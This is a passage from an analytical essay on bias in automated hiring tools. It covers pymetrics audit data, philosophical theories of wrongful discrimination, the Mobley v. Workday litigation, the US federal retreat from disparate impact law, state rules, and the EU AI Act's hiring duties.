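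With 25 models, the systemic rejection rate fell below 0.1%. If the models had made independent decisions, ten would have been enough. The simulation suggests that people can usually escape systemic rejection by applying widely, but they need more than twice as many applications because the models are similar. Even then, a recommendation only gets an applicant in front of a recruiter.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that systemic rejection at this stage shows much about who ends up without work. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, monoculture can change which people are left out but not how many. If three candidates apply for two jobs, one will be left out whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They add that passing a screen often does little for someone who is not then hired.

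Their argument is a good reason not to read the 4% as a rise in unemployment, but it doesn't settle how long each person stays out of work. If different people miss out in each round of hiring, many have short searches, but if the same people miss out every time, a few have very long ones. Bommasani and colleagues are most concerned about long spells out of work, which can use up savings and damage health, but their data don't record whether or when anyone found a job.

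### An older system and its owner's silence

The pymetrics results may not hold for other vendors. The company's games differ from résumé screening, and the data end in 2022, before employers began to use language models widely. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, language models from different developers also tended to reject the same profiles, but no comparable records show how such models affect real applicants.

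The results also do not establish that any employer broke the law. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but the researchers could not tell whether the models predicted good work or whether an equally useful model would have had a smaller gap. Many applicants were also outside the United States, and the most common city in the data was London, so for some of these positions the US four-fifths rule is only a benchmark.

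Harver, another hiring software company, bought pymetrics in August 2022. Lichtenberg reports that Harver did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the study. The data agreement gave pymetrics the right to begin fixing any problems before publication and to have the paper describe those efforts, but the paper describes none. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data, and want legislators to consider requiring access for researchers.

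## Is unintended bias wrongful discrimination, and who answers for it?

A gap like those in the pymetrics data is not necessarily wrongful, and philosophers disagree about what would make it so. Their answers are easiest to compare using the earlier example of the company whose software perfectly predicts who will stay two years. The company hires 35 people from group A and 25 from group B. Most members of group B live further from the office, but the two groups would do the job equally well, and nobody at the company wishes group B any harm.

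### Intent and disrespect

In *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong?* (1992), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it rests on the judgement that some people have less moral worth than others. He held that relying on a statistical generalisation is wrong only if it causes too much social harm. On this view, the company's software is not intrinsically wrong, because the company hasn't judged anyone to be worth less.

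Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) has a broader test. People can show disrespect without hostility, by failing to give someone's interests the weight they deserve. Suppose the managers learn that group B is losing jobs because of long commutes and do nothing. If they would have looked for a remedy had the same happened to group A, they are giving group B's interests too little weight. An auditor could not discover this by examining the model, because it depends on how the managers respond to its effects.

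Both versions fit the ordinary practice of blaming people for their attitudes. But group B loses the same number of jobs whether the managers are indifferent or unaware, and both versions make it easier for a company to avoid blame if it never checks its selection rates.

### Harm

In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because of the harm it does. Harm has to be measured against an alternative, such as a lottery among all 200 applicants, which would give each group 30 places on average. Compared with that lottery, the software in effect moves five jobs from group B to group A. The total stays at 60, so group B's loss equals group A's gain unless losses count for more when they fall on people who are already badly off, as they do in Lippert-Rasmussen's account.

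The company gains too, because all 60 of its hires stay, compared with 36 under the lottery. As noted earlier, it could keep all of that benefit and still hire 30 people from each group. The harm account therefore gives a reason against the company's choice if group B is already worse off, but little reason against it if group B consists of wealthy people with houses in the country.

The account is harder to defend when a bigot rejects an applicant who then finds a better job. The applicant ends up better off, but most people would still say that the bigot wronged them.

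### Compounding an earlier injustice

Deborah Hellman's account in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) depends on why group B lives further away. One of her examples is an insurer that refuses life insurance to women whose partners have beaten them, because they are more likely to die early. The insurer's forecast may be correct and its staff may sympathise with the women, but it uses the effect of a wrong done to them as its reason for making them worse off again. Hellman calls this compounding injustice and argues that people have a moral reason to avoid it.

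If housing discrimination pushed group B to the edge of the city, the tenure software compounds that injustice by turning it into a disadvantage in the job market. The software would not be compounding an injustice if group B's members lived there simply because they like living by the sea, even if all the numbers were the same.

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as prejudice in ratings, from injustice that changes the facts the data accurately record, such as segregation that causes long commutes.

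A critic could ask why the origin of a disadvantage should matter so much. Suppose one applicant has a long commute because of segregation and another because a flood destroyed their home. They are equally likely to quit and equally in need of work, yet Hellman's principle gives the company an extra reason to help the first but not the second. Her defenders can reply that the principle concerns the company's own part in a continuing wrong, and that other principles may still require the company to help the flood victim.

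Hellman says that other reasons can outweigh the principle, so it also leaves open how much weight it should have. When equal hiring has no downside for the company, the principle needs little weight to justify it. But if the company had more places to fill and equal hiring meant taking people who would leave, someone would have to decide how much turnover the company should accept to avoid compounding a wrong that others committed.

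### Responsibility without blame

Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, begins with a very similar case. Sandy is a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She looks for a home nearer her job at a suburban shopping centre, buys a car, finds a flat and then can't afford the deposit. She faces homelessness, although the people she dealt with mostly followed the rules and some were kind to her.

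Young uses the term structural injustice for cases where many people, pursuing their own aims within accepted rules, together leave some groups at risk of deprivation while widening the options of others. She thinks the legal approach of singling out whoever caused a harm fails when the cause is the combined effect of normal behaviour. She argues that everyone who contributes to such a process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility carries no blame for the past and usually requires people to act together.

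On Young's account, the company, the vendor, local landlords, the authority that plans the bus routes and the employees from group A who benefit all share responsibility in the tenure software case, though their responsibilities differ. Young suggests considering how much power each has over the process, how much each benefits, how strong an interest each has in changing it, and whether each belongs to a group that can already act together. The company has the power to offer remote work. Several employers in the same business park could pay for a bus that none of them would fund alone.

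The obvious danger of a responsibility shared by everyone is that nobody acts on it. Martha Nussbaum makes a related objection in her foreword to the book, arguing that people who have had a responsibility for years and done nothing are to blame for that failure, even if they were not to blame at the start. A company that first learns of its gap this year may deserve no blame, but one that has seen the same figures five years in a row would be harder to excuse.

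### Does an accurate prediction wrong anyone?

Someone could defend the tenure software by pointing out that it treats people with the same prospects identically. Everyone who would stay has a 50% chance of a job, whichever group they belong to, and everyone who would leave has none. The gap exists only because 50 people in group B would leave, compared with 30 in group A. Nobody has stereotyped or underestimated these people, so it seems none of them can complain of being misjudged.

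That is correct, but a person can have a complaint without having been misjudged. The prediction that someone will leave assumes that the company changes nothing. If a travel allowance would persuade 20 of those 50 people to stay, then those 20 would be leaving partly because of the company's own policy. They can complain that the company treated a condition it could have changed as their shortcoming.

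This reply holds only if the company could reasonably afford an arrangement that would keep these people. If it couldn't, their complaint is mainly against whoever made the city so hard to cross, and the company has only the shared responsibility that Young describes. Whether such an arrangement exists is an empirical question, and the company can't settle it by building a more accurate model of who leaves under the present arrangements.

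### Is less bias than a recruiter good enough?

Another objection is that recruiters discriminate too, as the experiment with 108 large US employers showed, so rejecting better software because it is imperfect leaves applicants worse off. This is a good argument for switching when the software is less biased. It doesn't show that the company may leave in a known bias that it could remove cheaply, because the company could then use a corrected version of the software instead of returning to recruiters.

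Bias can also fall on average but become concentrated on the same people. Suppose recruiters at four employers each wrongly reject half of all suitable women, independently of one another. About 6% of suitable women (0.5⁴) are then rejected by all four. If the employers switch to shared software that wrongly rejects only 30%, but always the same 30%, each employer rejects fewer suitable women, but the share rejected by all four rises from about 6% to 30%. The pymetrics models' rejections overlapped much less than this.

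In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove, because an algorithm's data, objective and outputs can all be stored and tested, while a recruiter's reasons are hard to recover. This holds only if the law requires companies to keep the records and let others examine them. Litigation against the software company Workday has since shown how important that requirement is.

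### The steps of a disparate impact claim

A disparate-impact claim, unlike a disparate-treatment claim, requires no proof of intent. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs, without showing that either measured the ability to do the work.

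The claimant must first identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

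Suppose groups A and B are racial groups and someone from group B sues over the tenure software. The hiring rates are 35% and 25%, but with 100 applicants in each group, *z* is only 1.5, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so a claim based on those rates looks weak. But at the screening stage, the software passes 70% of group A and 50% of group B, and *z* is 2.9. The claimant should therefore challenge the screen rather than the final result.

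The Supreme Court allowed a challenge to a single stage of a selection process in *Connecticut v. Teal* in 1982. Connecticut used a written test to decide which employees it would consider for promotion, and 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Court held that this final result was no defence, because the law protects each person's opportunity to compete, including that of the people the test excluded. A hiring process can therefore be unlawful even if a later stage offsets the disparity from an earlier one.

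The company couldn't safely respond by choosing 30 people from each race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court held that an employer that makes a race-based decision to avoid a disparate impact claim needs strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable. Offering a travel allowance to everyone with a long commute avoids this difficulty.

Age claims are easier for employers to defend against. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer has to show only that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, not that it had no less discriminatory alternative. This matters because the largest current case centres on age.

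### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says companies using its recruiting software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes one application he submitted at 12:55 a.m. that was rejected within the hour. He also alleged that the software drew on biased training data and used pymetrics assessments.

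Judge Rita Lin had to assume these allegations were true and decide whether they could amount to a legal claim. Title VII covers employers and their agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to its software a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. She had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know about the screening and so could not have intended it, and without liability for agents, it seemed nobody would answer for it.

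Lin also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

The rulings since then have changed which claims can continue.

| Claim or theory | Position |
|---|---|
| Workday intended to discriminate | Dismissed in 2024, but could return if evidence emerges |
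| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed in 2024 |
| Workday acted as employers' agent | Allowed to proceed |
| Disparate impact on Black applicants, women, disabled applicants and people over 40 | Allowed to proceed |
| Violations of California's anti-discrimination law | Allowed to proceed in June 2026 |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed in June 2026 on procedural grounds |
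| Workday is liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring | Struck out in June 2026 as unauthorised |

In May 2025 Lin provisionally approved a collective action over alleged age discrimination, allowing other applicants to join. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), she found that the complaint plausibly described one policy applied to everyone. Workday objected that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

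Workday also argued that the age law's disparate impact rule protects employees but not applicants. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but Lin rejected it in March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling early, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), but an appeals court could still overturn it later.

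The ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that applicants outside California can use the state's law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Lin also held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. She let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, argue that the tools treat medical leave and employment gaps as proxies for poor health.

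None of these rulings finds that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday denies it, telling HR Dive that its tools look only at job qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring.

The early evidence is suggestive at best. If each application has a 2% chance of leading to an offer, about 13% of people will get 100 rejections in a row by chance. If each has a 10% chance of passing the first screen, fewer than one person in 30,000 would fail that screen 100 times in a row by chance. What can be inferred from the rejections therefore depends on when they occurred and who or what made them. A rejection in the middle of the night was probably automatic, but it could have come from a fixed rule the employer wrote, such as a required licence.

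According to court filings cited by Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software. That total doesn't show how many applications an AI feature scored, or how many it caused employers to reject.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The company says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed most of the people who joined. It also says plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from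 nearly 500 that had not.

This last comparison isn't persuasive. People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their accounts would be full of rejections either way. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, with and without the features. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### The federal retreat

While the case proceeded, the US government turned against the disparate impact law on which it depends. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that disparate impact liability violates the Constitution because it requires employers to rebalance outcomes by race. The order told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' critical analysis,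 *Trump's Executive Order*, it also pushed agencies to ask courts to lift existing settlements.

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. According to Manatt's *DOJ*, a law firm's summary, the opinion describes disparate impact, properly understood, as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination". That reading bases the legal doctrine on the intent view. Unequal outcomes would matter as evidence of a hidden motive, so the law would not cover the tenure software, which has no such motive behind it.

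The opinion has not changed the statute. It doesn't bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that individuals can still sue under Title VII and state law. Mobley's case is private, so it can continue. But applicants who can't afford years of litigation have lost much of the help they could once expect from the government.

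The commission has also begun to remove the records and guidance that support such claims. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring large employers to report the race and sex of their workers. By October it had asked the White House to review its plan to withdraw the guidelines on selection tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Later that month it voted to rescind its guidance on rejecting applicants because of arrests and convictions, a common automated filter that affects racial groups unequally.

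Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintended bias. An employer that stops testing may please the federal government, but it will have less to show a court if an applicant sues.

### What the states have done

Several states have moved the other way. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) lists an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending a discrimination claim on the ground that they used an automated tool. The state's civil rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

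These rules are still unsettled. Colorado's 2024 law would have required employers using high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. New York City has required annual bias audits since 2023, but a state audit found in December 2025 that enforcement had been ineffective. The city's agency had misdirected complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially.

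The states' laws may face a federal challenge. The 2025 order also told the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors.

### The European Union's duties

European law already prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The tenure software has a legitimate aim, but if a travel allowance would keep as many staff, the software may not be necessary.

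The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone has shown harm. It classifies any AI system intended for recruitment or selection as high-risk, including systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The provider, usually the vendor, must manage risks, examine its data for likely biases, document the system, design it for human oversight and monitor it after sale. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess.

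The employer, which the Act calls a deployer, has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. If the employer controls the input data, it has to make sure the data are relevant and representative.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including a ban since February 2025 on most systems that infer people's emotions at work.

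The Act would not prohibit the tenure software. A provider could examine its data, find them accurate, record the disparity and still sell the product. The Act's duties mainly make it harder for the provider to say it didn't know about it. This matters most on the views of Eidelson and Nussbaum, because both judge people partly by what they do once they know.

### Who answers along the supply chain

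When a screening tool is built on a general language model, at least three organisations shape each decision, and none of them sees the whole process.

| | What it controls | What it can usually observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and post-training | The model's behaviour in tests, but rarely any hiring result |
| Vendor | The target variable or prompt, the inputs and the default settings | Scores across many employers |
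| Employer | Whether to use the tool, its settings and whom to hire | Its own decisions and how its staff perform |

An age penalty could begin in the developer's post-training, pass through the vendor's prompt, and lead to someone's rejection only because the employer set a high cut-off. Each organisation could truthfully say that its contribution would have done little harm without the others'.

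Evidence is scattered in the same way. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 ruling on what Workday had to give the plaintiffs. Workday didn't have to hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results for legal advice. It also didn't have to produce its customers' applicant records, because it had no right to demand them from the customers. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead.

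The court did order Workday to produce its own workforce reports, including those the commission now proposes to abolish, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include ages, so their expert could not analyse the effect on older applicants. Claimants may therefore never obtain the records that Kleinberg and colleagues hoped would make algorithms easier to challenge, even if those records exist.

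Employers remain liable for their own selection practices even when a vendor supplied the tool, and under Lin's rulings the vendor may be liable as well. It is less clear whether the developer of the underlying model is liable. A general language model resembles the spreadsheet in Lin's example, because its maker sells it for many purposes and may not know that anyone is using it to hire. But unlike a spreadsheet, the model evaluates the applicants. Lin focuses on the function an employer delegates, and an employer that delegates screening to a vendor has not obviously delegated anything to the company whose model the vendor uses.

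The EU's AI Act addresses part of this gap. An employer that uses a general chatbot to screen applicants makes it a high-risk system and can take on a provider's legal duties. An employer that improvises a screener with a short prompt may therefore have more legal responsibility than one that buys a finished product, though it is probably less able to test for bias. Developers of general models must also give companies that build on those models information about their capabilities and limits.

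Young's criteria would divide responsibility for correcting bias differently from the way a court would assign liability. The vendor has the most power over the target variable, and it can compare results across employers to find a gap that no single employer could detect. Employers can jointly refuse to buy tools that come without results for each kind of job. Rejected applicants have the strongest interest in change, but they seldom know which software assessed them or who else it rejected.
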